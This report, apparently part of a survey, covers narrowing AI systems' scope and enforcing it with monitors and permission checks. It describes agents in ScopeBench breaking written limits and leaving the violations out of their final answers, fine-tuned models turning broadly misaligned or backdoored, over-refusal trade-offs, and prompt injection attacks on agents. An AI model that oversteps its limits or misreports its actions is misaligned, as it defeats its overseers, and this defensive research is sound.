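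When a detector shows where a system performs poorly and better data are hard to get, safety engineers often shrink the operational design domain (ODD). This makes the safety argument easier but the product less useful. If the air taxi often left its ODD, it would often have to hand over control. Torens and colleagues note that the alternatives to a smaller scope are a more reliable network or a fallback that does the job nearly as well.

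### Rules for aircraft and cars

Europe is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) reported its progress for a September 2026 conference: it had published its second set of guidance in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications on November 10, 2025, and proposed a third edition of the guidance on June 3, 2026.

The 2024 guidance relies heavily on ODDs. Developers have to list the ODD's parameters, monitor whether inputs stay within the expected ranges and distributions, and tell users about unsafe conditions in time to act. The ODD should also cover dependencies between parameters. For example, the safe range for speed may change with altitude. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (November 2025) observed that developers had no further guidance on how to define ODDs, and proposed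 its own method.

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants about the boundaries of a system's intended domain and what the system should not be used for. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs training, clear alerts and a workable way to take over.

Driving regulation has moved further. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules center on a safety case and a company safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the March draft, manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the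 authorities, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says a vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver inside its operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer that chooses a narrow ODD therefore has to meet the same standard, but in fewer situations.

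A driverless-taxi company might start with certain streets in one city, in any weather except snow. Its booking system can refuse a trip to an address outside the area, but it can't ensure that the car stays within these limits once the trip has begun. If snow starts to fall, there is no driver to take over, so the car needs a fallback such as pulling over and calling for help. Even a familiar route can change. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that has to take a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge is closed. To add snow or tunnels to the ODD, the company would have to collect data, test the car in the new conditions and extend the safety case.

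A car on a highway can't safely switch off, but the refund agent can usually stop in the middle of a conversation and hand the case to a person without putting anyone in danger.

A broad system can also have narrow monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose dividing a car's ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own backup. In dense traffic, the backup could be a forward radar that triggers the emergency brake. On a highway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car early. Each backup would do one job with fewer false alarms, and the car could still drive in both places. The car would need to recognize reliably which micro-ODD it is in, just as separate norms for the general assistant's different jobs would need reliable labels.

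### A hypothetical pilot for acne prescriptions

In medicine, human oversight could loosen as evidence builds. Suppose a regulator approves a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

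Because the scope is narrow, the physician keeps reviewing the same kind of decision, so past reviews help predict how the AI will perform with the next patient. An AI that made mistakes with 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error. An AI with a 0.6% error rate would have the same chance over 500 patients. A faultless record would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 3% after 100 patients, or below 0.6% after 500, provided that the physician catches every mistake and later patients resemble earlier ones.

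If an assistant treated 200 conditions equally often, the same 500 patients would provide two or three cases of each. The reviewer would learn little about how well it treated any one condition, and good results with acne would be weak evidence that it treated heart disease well. The reviewer would also need to know far more medicine.

The short list also limits the damage. A wrong skin cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong heart drug, so it is more acceptable to find some mistakes after the patient has received the prescription. In the later stages, many mistakes may never be found. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of prescriptions were wrong, the sample would contain an error in only about 18% of weeks. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20%, the sample would almost certainly reveal the problem within a week. Weekly sampling is therefore much better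 at catching a general decline than a rare mistake.

Even with this schedule, someone or something must still detect when a case is outside the system's domain. A patient with a rash that only looks like acne is outside it, but may send in the same kind of request as everyone else. In the first stage, a physician has a chance to notice before treatment starts. Later, the AI usually has to detect the problem by itself. Even the early reviews may be weaker than they look. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so a physician who has just approved 90 good prescriptions may read the next one less carefully.

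### How far the approach extends to language models

Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much of this practice can still be used when the AI is a language model. They think nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to certify them directly, so engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can step in. Nuclear power stations work in a similar way. One system runs the plant, another steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, but the other two make shutdowns rare.

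To design such protection, engineers must first know what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this feasible for an AI system with a specific function, because its hazards follow from that function and where people use it. For a general-purpose model, engineers would have to consider everything that anyone might ask of it, in every setting. Narrowing a system's scope also removes some hazards. A medical adviser built on a language model never needs to give instructions for making chemical weapons, so its developer can block access to that ability.

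The protective system, or *guard*, also has to detect what is happening, which is hardest with language models. An air taxi's guard can read an altimeter, but a chat's guard usually needs another AI model to interpret the text, and that model can make mistakes too. Even a correct interpretation may not show whether the use is acceptable. If someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, Bloomfield and Rushby note, the guard may be unable to tell whether the model is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. They conclude that a guard of this kind can provide only weak assurance.

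They are more optimistic when an ordinary program can check the model's output. If a model writes a schedule, the program can test it for conflicts regardless of how the model produced it. The shop's checks on order status and payment method work the same way. For a loan decision, the checker could ask the model what change would have led to approval and compare the answer with the bank's policy. It could also rerun the application with a different race or gender to see whether the decision changes. These checks have limits, because a model may give a misleading explanation or discriminate through a related detail such as a postal code.

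The checks should also be outside the model. Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests, but those refusals depend on the same understanding of the situation as the rest of its behavior. If the model misunderstands a harmful request, it may also fail to refuse it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such training helps but doubt that anyone can guarantee how much.

They argue that language models have no explicit picture of the world and will therefore fail often, which is hard to reconcile with how much the models can now do. They also make an argument about evidence that does not depend on this claim. They compare two systems that each fail once in a million uses. One has 100 possible faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. The other has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, testers will have seen practically all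 of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Fixing every fault they had seen would make the first system almost faultless but leave the second nearly as unreliable as before.

A narrower job may bring a system closer to the first case, because there are fewer kinds of situation in which something can go wrong, but how much closer is uncertain. Even a car that drives in only one city encounters many rare events, and customers can describe a broken kettle in many different ways.

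## Can a general-purpose language model be held to one purpose?

The shop's refund agent runs on a model that can also write poems, explain chemistry and debug code. Researchers use the term *scoping* for making such a model answer only the requests that belong to its job. Developers can instruct the model to refuse everything else, train it to refuse, or try to remove the abilities that the job doesn't need. If scoping worked perfectly, any off-topic answer would mean something had gone wrong, and monitoring would be much easier.

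### Training a model to refuse

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of scoping methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They gave each method an *accept set* of requests the model should answer and a *reject set* of requests it should refuse, usually with 2,048 examples in each. They then tested the model on new requests of both kinds, and on off-topic requests from categories that had not appeared in training. A shop can't list every irrelevant thing its customers might type, so it should care most about these unfamiliar requests.

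Yunis and colleagues compared five basic methods:

- A system prompt names the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that."
- Fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer to requests in the accept set and the fixed refusal to those in the reject set.
- Preference training shows the model both replies to each request and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.
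- A probe leaves the language model unchanged. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and decides whether to let the request through. An operator could also use such a signal to send the request to a different agent, as Shaheen and Mendelson suggest for their detector.
- Circuit breakers retrain the model so that its activations change on off-topic requests and stay the same on permitted ones.

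Circuit breakers, which other researchers had designed to block dangerous requests, add up two penalties during training:

penalty on accept set = ‖new activations − old activations‖²

penalty on reject set = max(0, cos(new activations, old activations))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The second penalty therefore pushes the model's activations on an off-topic request away from their old direction until the model can no longer answer sensibly. Yunis and colleagues counted this breakdown as a rejection.

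In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to accept six categories of language task, such as summarizing articles and judging the sentiment of reviews, and reject mathematics and programming. In another, the two sets changed places. The unfamiliar requests included biology questions and requests for recipes. Each cell gives the share that the model refused in the language setting, followed by the share in the mathematics setting:

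| Method | In-scope requests | Off-topic requests of a kind seen in training | Unfamiliar off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
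| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

With only a prompt, the model refused fewer than half of the unfamiliar requests in both settings. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated mistakes on the kinds of request it had covered and made the model much better at its permitted tasks. But in the language setting, the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the model with only a prompt, even though both had the same prompt. Circuit breakers and probes did much better on unfamiliar requests, but in most cases they also refused more legitimate requests.

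Fine-tuning probably did poorly because the reject examples weren't varied enough. If the shop trains its agent to refuse recipes and poems, the agent can get a perfect score in training by learning to refuse anything about food or verse, and it will still answer a chemistry question. If the reject set also contains chemistry, tax advice, football and computer code, "refuse whatever isn't about refunds" becomes the simpler rule. When Yunis and colleagues added more categories to the reject set, fine-tuning improved until it was the best method overall, while circuit breakers did better when the examples were less varied. The number of examples mattered less, since most methods worked well with as few as 128.

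Most methods also refused unfamiliar requests more often in the mathematics setting, where the model had two categories to accept instead of six. But the model was also trained on six categories of reject examples instead of two, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the narrower scope and how much from the more varied training.

Yunis and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and preference training altered the model's activations mainly at the end of the request, while circuit breakers altered them throughout. That may be why circuit breakers held up better when the researchers tried to trick the model. But circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small changes in training length could make the results much worse. For most uses, Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a probe.

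### Disguised requests

Tests by Lei and colleagues showed that an off-topic request is harder to refuse when it looks like part of the job. The system prompts of their 21 agents set out each agent's role, what it could and couldn't do, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal, and examples. These prompts were much more detailed than the single instruction Yunis and colleagues had used. Every agent received the same 3,351 exam questions in plain and disguised form.

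The averages of 12% and 71% quoted earlier for these tests come from the introduction to Lei and colleagues' paper, and they don't match its detailed results. In the detailed results, 12% is the share of plain questions that three large models failed to refuse. On the disguised questions, that share rose by 71 percentage points, to 83%. Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, agents failed to refuse about 30% of the plain questions in English and 74% of the disguised ones.

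Models varied very widely around these averages. An agent built on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. One built on Llama-3.3 refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. Some of the leading closed models of 2025 did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both kinds and still accepted nearly every legitimate request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but 63% of the disguised ones.

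Lei and colleagues found that a human-resources assistant became more likely to answer disguised questions once it had answered one. With Llama-3.3, the assistant normally refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% when it had just answered one. Its refusal rate for plain questions fell from almost 100% to 53%. All five models they tested refused fewer disguised questions after answering one, though two still refused nearly all plain questions.

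Part of the problem seems to be that models lose track of the system prompt by the time they have read the user's message. Lei and colleagues tried adding a reminder after each message that told the model to return to its system prompt before answering. This one sentence had a large effect, but not always a good one:

| Model | Disguised questions refused: before → after | In-scope requests accepted: before → after |
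|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 4% → 85% | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 24% → 97% | 85% → 86% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 28% → 80% | 95% → 84% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 18% → 69% | 74% → 37% |
| GPT-5 | 63% → 73% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% → 94% | 97% → 57% |

The reminder repaired most of the damage in Llama-3.3 with almost no side effects, but it made the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent refuse over 40% of the requests it was supposed to handle, too many for any shop to accept. A second version asked the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding, to remove some of the disguise. It raised GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions to 75%, but Llama-3.3's only to 37%. An operator would have to test a reminder on the exact model and language it plans to use, because the reminder that worked tolerably for one Mistral model in English made the same model refuse about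 four in five legitimate requests in Hindi.

### Keeping to a role under pressure

A physics exam question is easy to recognize as off-topic for a shoe shop's assistant. Many real conflicts, however, arise within the subject of the job and can't be recognized by topic. A student may ask a tutor for the full solution to a problem, or a customer may beg the refund agent for an exception.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for plausible users who might lead a model to break the rules of its role. The idea comes from *fuzzing*, which finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The system keeps a grid of 64 cells, each combining one of the role's four rules with a type of user behavior, such as asking for step-by-step guidance while making small talk. It directs new conversations toward cells it has not yet covered. GPT-5-mini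 played the users and judged the replies.

The roles included a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer and an agent that managed customer records. Failures were concentrated where the role required the model to withhold help the user asked for, such as a complete solution or a quick investment tip. General assistants learn to be helpful, so a role that requires them to withhold help may conflict with most of their training. The refund agent must do this every time a customer wants money that the policy doesn't allow.

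Different models could also break the same instructions in opposite ways. When asked to play a menacing game character, the open-weight models ignored the player's signals that the scene had become too distressing, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the character altogether. A monitor tuned to one model's mistakes could therefore miss those of a replacement model, even if the system prompt stayed the same.

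Ghate and colleagues also asked a language model to invent difficult users without the grid. With the same number of conversations, this method covered only 39% to 69% of the cells, compared with at least 89% for the full system, and found fewer kinds of violation. A shop that tests its agent with whatever difficult customers its staff can think of may get similarly incomplete results.

An agent that can take actions has a stronger incentive to break its limits when they block its goal. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents authorized security tests of web applications, with written limits on what they could touch or change. They designed all 30 tasks so that an agent could finish only by breaking the limits, which made stopping the right response.

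Depending on the model, agents stayed within the limits in 34% to 87% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34%, although Opus was slightly better at the tasks when there were no limits. The model that obeyed most often, Trinity Large Thinking, finished only 12% of the tasks when there were no limits, so it may have obeyed partly because it was less capable. Writing the limits as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

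These violation rates are for agents that had no permitted way to succeed. Caldwell and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for ordinary jobs, where the agent can usually succeed without breaking the rules. The refund agent can always say no or call a human, but it might face some of the same pressure if its instructions told it to leave every customer satisfied.

The agents' final answers were a poor guide to whether they had stayed in scope. Checking those answers proved 227 violations. Another model read the full records of the remaining runs and flagged 331 of them. That model was overcautious, and a human expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags sampled. But in 46 of the 331 runs, the record contained the forbidden information, so the agent must have gone out of scope even though it left the information out of its final answer.

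### Removing abilities instead of forbidding their use

A disguised chemistry question works only if the model knows chemistry. If it didn't, the operator wouldn't have to rely on the model's judgment of what is in scope. The simplest way to get such a model would be to train a small one from scratch only on refund conversations.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a network trained only on a hard task may fail to learn it. They trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros. Each of four simple tasks was to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. A harder task was to do the same for all 16 positions together. When the training data contained only the harder task, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. When the data also contained the simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it,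 typically within 200 million examples.

The likely explanation is that a network can solve the harder task by combining the answers to the four simple ones, but has great difficulty learning it directly. Some narrow skills may therefore need broad training. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. A refund agent might, because a customer could explain a return by describing a wedding, a flood or a quarrel with a neighbor. Training only on refund conversations might not teach a model enough language to follow these stories.

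The alternative is to start with a general model and *prune* it, which means deleting the parts of the network that a task doesn't seem to need. Michaud and colleagues measured each neuron's importance by removing it and recording how much the network's average error on the desired task changed. They then deleted neurons, starting with the least important.

Michaud and colleagues pruned a small network as far as they could while keeping one skill. Skills often shared neurons, so pruning did not reliably leave a network that could do only one job. A little extra training could often restore part of another skill, and how much it restored depended on the random numbers used to initialize the network.

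They had more success when they first trained the network on the wanted skill with an added penalty:

penalty = Σ over neurons √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

A neuron's weights are numbers that set how strongly it affects and responds to the rest of the network. If one neuron has weights of 3 and 4 and another has none, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5, but if each neuron has one of those weights, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. Because training favors a lower penalty, it tends to concentrate the useful weights in a few neurons and reduce the others' weights to zero. After this training, the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning.

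Michaud and colleagues then made smaller versions of a real language model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, for predicting Python code. Pruning (deleting parts of the model) followed by extra training took less data than training a new model of the same size. It also beat *distillation*, in which a new small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, which suggests that the model had no separate set of "Python neurons" for pruning to keep.

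These experiments show that a smaller model can do one job well, but not that it can do only that job, because Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned language models could still do. A small refund model would be cheaper to run, but the shop would have to check whether it still answered chemistry questions.

*Unlearning* trains an existing model to perform badly on the unwanted ability. The model may suppress the ability without losing it, so that a short period of further training, or perhaps a clever prompt, brings it back. Distillation could help. A developer could unlearn the ability in a large model and then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model would not inherit the old model's weights, so it should have less hidden ability to recover. This would probably cost much more than unlearning alone, and the fresh model could still pick up the ability from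 any traces of it in the outputs it copied.

Developers can also remove unwanted material from the training data. This should work better for isolated facts than for abilities that follow from general competence. Hacking, for example, draws on skills that a developer may want to keep, such as reading code and working out why a program fails. A model with those skills may be able to infer much of what the removed material would have taught it. For the refund agent, filtering could never be thorough enough, because the shop would have to remove nearly everything except the material that teaches the language skills the agent needs.

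### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects far from its training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and gave dangerous advice.

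Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1. These questions were particularly good at bringing out the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% for GPT-4o on a broader set of 48 questions.

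Training on secure code had no such effect. More surprisingly, neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent that the examples imply. A programmer who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, unlike someone who writes them on request for a class.

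Experiments on a model's internal activations support something like this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a set of directions in a Qwen model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and seem to represent a kind of character. After fine-tuning without intervention, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the experimenters removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero. When they added the directions to a model that had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. This is strong evidence for one model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

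Other training data can produce the effect, including bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and sequences of numbers with sinister associations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Pushing the model's activations toward honesty while it wrote lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%.

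Most of these datasets came at least partly from other language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead used chemistry answers that people had written on a public website. They trained one model on the most downvoted answers and another on the most upvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, though the model trained on the downvoted answers became more so.

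The result for the popular answers is worrying, because a company might consider such data safe. But the percentages are less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes earlier work in which the rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A single rate also can't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has become generally worse at answering questions. Zhang and colleagues note that fine-tuning can make a model forget some of its earlier safety training, which might produce harmful answers without any change of character.

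Training less does not reliably prevent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly grew as the model got better at predicting the narrow data, and changing how the learning rate varied during training didn't help. Betley and colleagues found no simple stopping point that would keep the new skill and avoid misalignment. Adding ordinary, harmless data seems more promising. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work that recommends mixing such data into narrow training sets, partly because developers don't normally train on narrow data alone.

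A shop that fine-tunes its agent on correct refunds and polite refusals is closer to the harmless secure-code experiment than to the insecure-code one. But if the shop's old transcripts include many cases in which staff invented reasons to deny valid claims, training on them could teach the agent not only a strict refund policy but also that it is the kind of assistant that deceives customers.

Limiting the agent to refund requests would not necessarily prevent such a change from affecting its behavior. Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when the format of a question resembled the training data, and a scoped agent's daily conversations resemble its training data by design. They also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the message. An operator who tests the agent on a few general questions after fine-tuning could find nothing wrong and still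 deploy a model that behaves badly with customers.

### What a monitor can assume about a scoped model

A monitor can treat an off-topic answer from a well-scoped agent as useful evidence. Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are off-topic, and refuses 95% of those, leaving five off-topic answers. A person could read all five if the monitor can pick them out without many false alarms. If the agent refused only 30%, it would give 70 off-topic answers, many of them harmless chat. Better scoping makes each remaining case more worth investigating. Lei and colleagues' finding about repeated failures also suggests that the monitor should watch the rest of a conversation more closely after one off-topic answer.

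A monitor may not catch the off-topic requests that the agent misses. If the agent misses 5% of these requests and the monitor misses 10%, only 0.5% would get past both if their errors were independent. But if the monitor is a similar language model that reads the same text, a disguised request that gets past the agent may also get past the monitor. In the worst case, all 5% would get through. A monitor that checks something else, such as the record of the agent's tool calls or the agent's answer without the customer's message, should make fewer of the same mistakes.

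A long record of refusals does not show that the model has lost an ability. Unless the developer has removed the ability and tested for its return, the monitor has to allow for any kind of answer or action the underlying model can produce. This weakens one of the main attractions of narrow scope, because the model could still do almost as many things, even though it normally does fewer.

Each round of fine-tuning also makes the monitor's baseline for normal behavior less reliable. The shop should rerun its tests on refund conversations in their usual format, on unrelated questions, and on cases where the right response is to withhold help. An anomaly detector trained on the old model's logs may need logs from the new model, and the shop would have to check those for misconduct before treating them as normal.

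However a model is trained, its refusals depend on its own understanding of the request, as Bloomfield and Rushby warned. A limit on the agent's tools applies whether or not the model understands the request.

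## Can an agent's task be turned into permissions that a program can check?

Taking tools away is a crude way to apply *least privilege*, an old security rule that a program or agent should have only the access its task needs. A refund agent with six tools instead of 15 follows the rule in part, but its return tool still works on every order in the database. To follow the rule fully, the shop has to define permitted returns precisely enough for an ordinary program to check each one before it happens.

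### Why least privilege is hard for agents

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks its permissions from a list and shows them to the user at installation. Analysts can inspect the app's code to see whether it needs those permissions. A general-purpose agent has no fixed code and no developer who picks permissions for a fixed set of tasks. In effect, the model writes a new program for each request.

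Suppose a programmer asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a project tracker saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to the programmer's account. If the programmer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the tracker. The system has to work out the new permissions, and by then the agent may have read text that a stranger posted on the page.

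In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define excess privilege as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. They admit that this set is often unknown in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the set also depends on how the agent chooses to do the job. An agent writing a report could process the records locally or send them to an outside service. If it uses the outside service, it may need every permission it requests, even though local processing would have needed fewer.

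The refund agent is more like the phone app than the general assistant is. Like the app's developer, the shop knows the job before any customer arrives, so it can write one policy for all conversations. The general assistant needs different permissions for almost every request.

Letting the model judge its own permissions works badly. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of 544 scenarios. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models, including GPT-5, to 122 real tools without added defenses. The agents misused their privileges in 84.8% of cases on average when someone tried to manipulate them. Newer models may resist manipulation better, but that rate was far too high for the model's judgment to be the only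 safeguard.

### A policy for the refund agent

A checkable policy for the refund agent could look like this. The amounts are invented, and most of the other rules turn the simulated shop's written policy into tests:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent may find a customer, show a profile, show an order, start a return and call a person. The checker blocks every other call. |
| Arguments | A return must name a delivered order that belongs to the verified customer, items from that order, and either the original payment method or a gift card on the customer's profile. |
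| Data flows | The customer number must come from the identity check, never from the chat or a note on an order. Order details may go only to that customer or to staff. |
| Amounts | The agent may refund up to $200 per return and $300 per customer per day. Anything above that goes to a person. |

The policy blocks whatever it doesn't list, as the network profile of a household device does. The return tool's inputs don't include the order's owner, its status or the prices, so the checker has to look these up.

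Suppose Maya passes the identity check as customer 17 and asks to return one of two $45 lamps from order 4051. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the lamp and the card she paid with. The checker confirms that customer 17 owns the order, that it has arrived, that the lamp and the card match the record, and that Maya has had no other refunds today. It then allows the call. It would also have allowed the call if the agent had picked the wrong lamp, because both lamps are in the order.

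Maya then asks to return a $60 kettle from order 4052. The agent accepts her explanation and makes the call, but the database lists customer 23 as the order's owner. The checker blocks the return, records which rule the call broke and sends the agent an error message. Maya's explanation can't affect the result because the checker doesn't use the chat as input.

The daily limit is harder to enforce because it depends on what happens outside the current chat. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that may each buy one item, although the user wanted only one in total. Similarly, if Maya opened two chats at once, both could show that she had received nothing today, and the agent in each could then approve $200. The checker has to reserve the money in a single step that no other chat can interrupt. It also has to detect repeated attempts, because a refund may have gone through even if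 the payment system timed out, and an agent that tries again in a slightly different way could pay twice.

The limits in a correct policy can also fail to reach the system that enforces it. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, but the agent receives a credential that lets it send any email. The credential is valid, and the mail service has no record of the narrower limit. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could reach the database without going through the checker.

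### Fixed rules for a role or a kind of tool

Many companies give an agent all the access that an employee in the same role might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much of this access could be removed at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with granting everything, fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the necessary permissions raised this to 84.4%.

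The second figure includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company could tolerate a rate below 10%. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

Department limits removed so little because each department did many kinds of work. The refund agent does only one kind, so limits for its role should be almost as tight as limits for each task, and a model wouldn't have to infer what each task needs. Noyan didn't test a role this narrow.

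Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, applies fixed rules to types of tools. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. SEAgent also tracks how information moves between users, agents and tools. One rule blocks a sensitive write action if information from an unfiltered outside source could have influenced it. Unlike the refund policy, SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids. The operator of a broad agent therefore doesn't have to list everything the agent may do, but SEAgent will also allow a harmful call that nobody foresaw.

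The main threat to such systems is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. AgentDojo, a widely used test, simulates these attacks in banking, travel and office work. They succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent.

Ji and colleagues measured the cost on ordinary tasks, comparing SEAgent with an earlier design called IsolateGPT. IsolateGPT keeps each tool in a separate compartment run by its own language model and flags calls that depart from a central plan:

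| Tools in the task | Correct calls: unprotected | Correct calls: IsolateGPT | Correct calls: SEAgent | False positives: IsolateGPT | False positives: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% | 18% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% | 6% | 5% |

Ji and colleagues summarize IsolateGPT's drawbacks as a drop of up to 34% in task success and up to 20% false positives. In their detailed results, the 34-point gap is between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on two-tool tasks, where IsolateGPT scored 42 points below the unprotected agent. SEAgent roughly kept the unprotected agent's success rate, although it lost 8 points on two-tool tasks, and 24 points on them in a separate test with its memory component switched on.

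### A new policy for each task

In Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each request and writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and limits their arguments. An ordinary program then checks every tool call and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow.

The agent often learns what it needs only after it starts work, so the model can propose changes to the policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

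*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy may not permit anything that the old one forbade. A solver, a program that settles such logical comparisons exactly, checks this. In the refund example, lowering the limit from $200 to $100 would pass. If a note on an order led the model to permit returns from order 4052, the solver would find the newly permitted call, and the change would need approval. Someone who manipulates the model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed, though they can still narrow them.

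On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. In this test, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every change that widened the agent's permissions. With a careful human reviewer, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened the permissions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

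However, Progent is designed for cases where the user is honest and the danger comes from other text the agent reads. A shop can't assume that its customers are honest. If a model wrote the policy from Maya's message, she could influence what the agent is allowed to do for her. Shi and colleagues also let an operator write permanent rules that a generated policy can't override, and the shop's refund rules should be among them.

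### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

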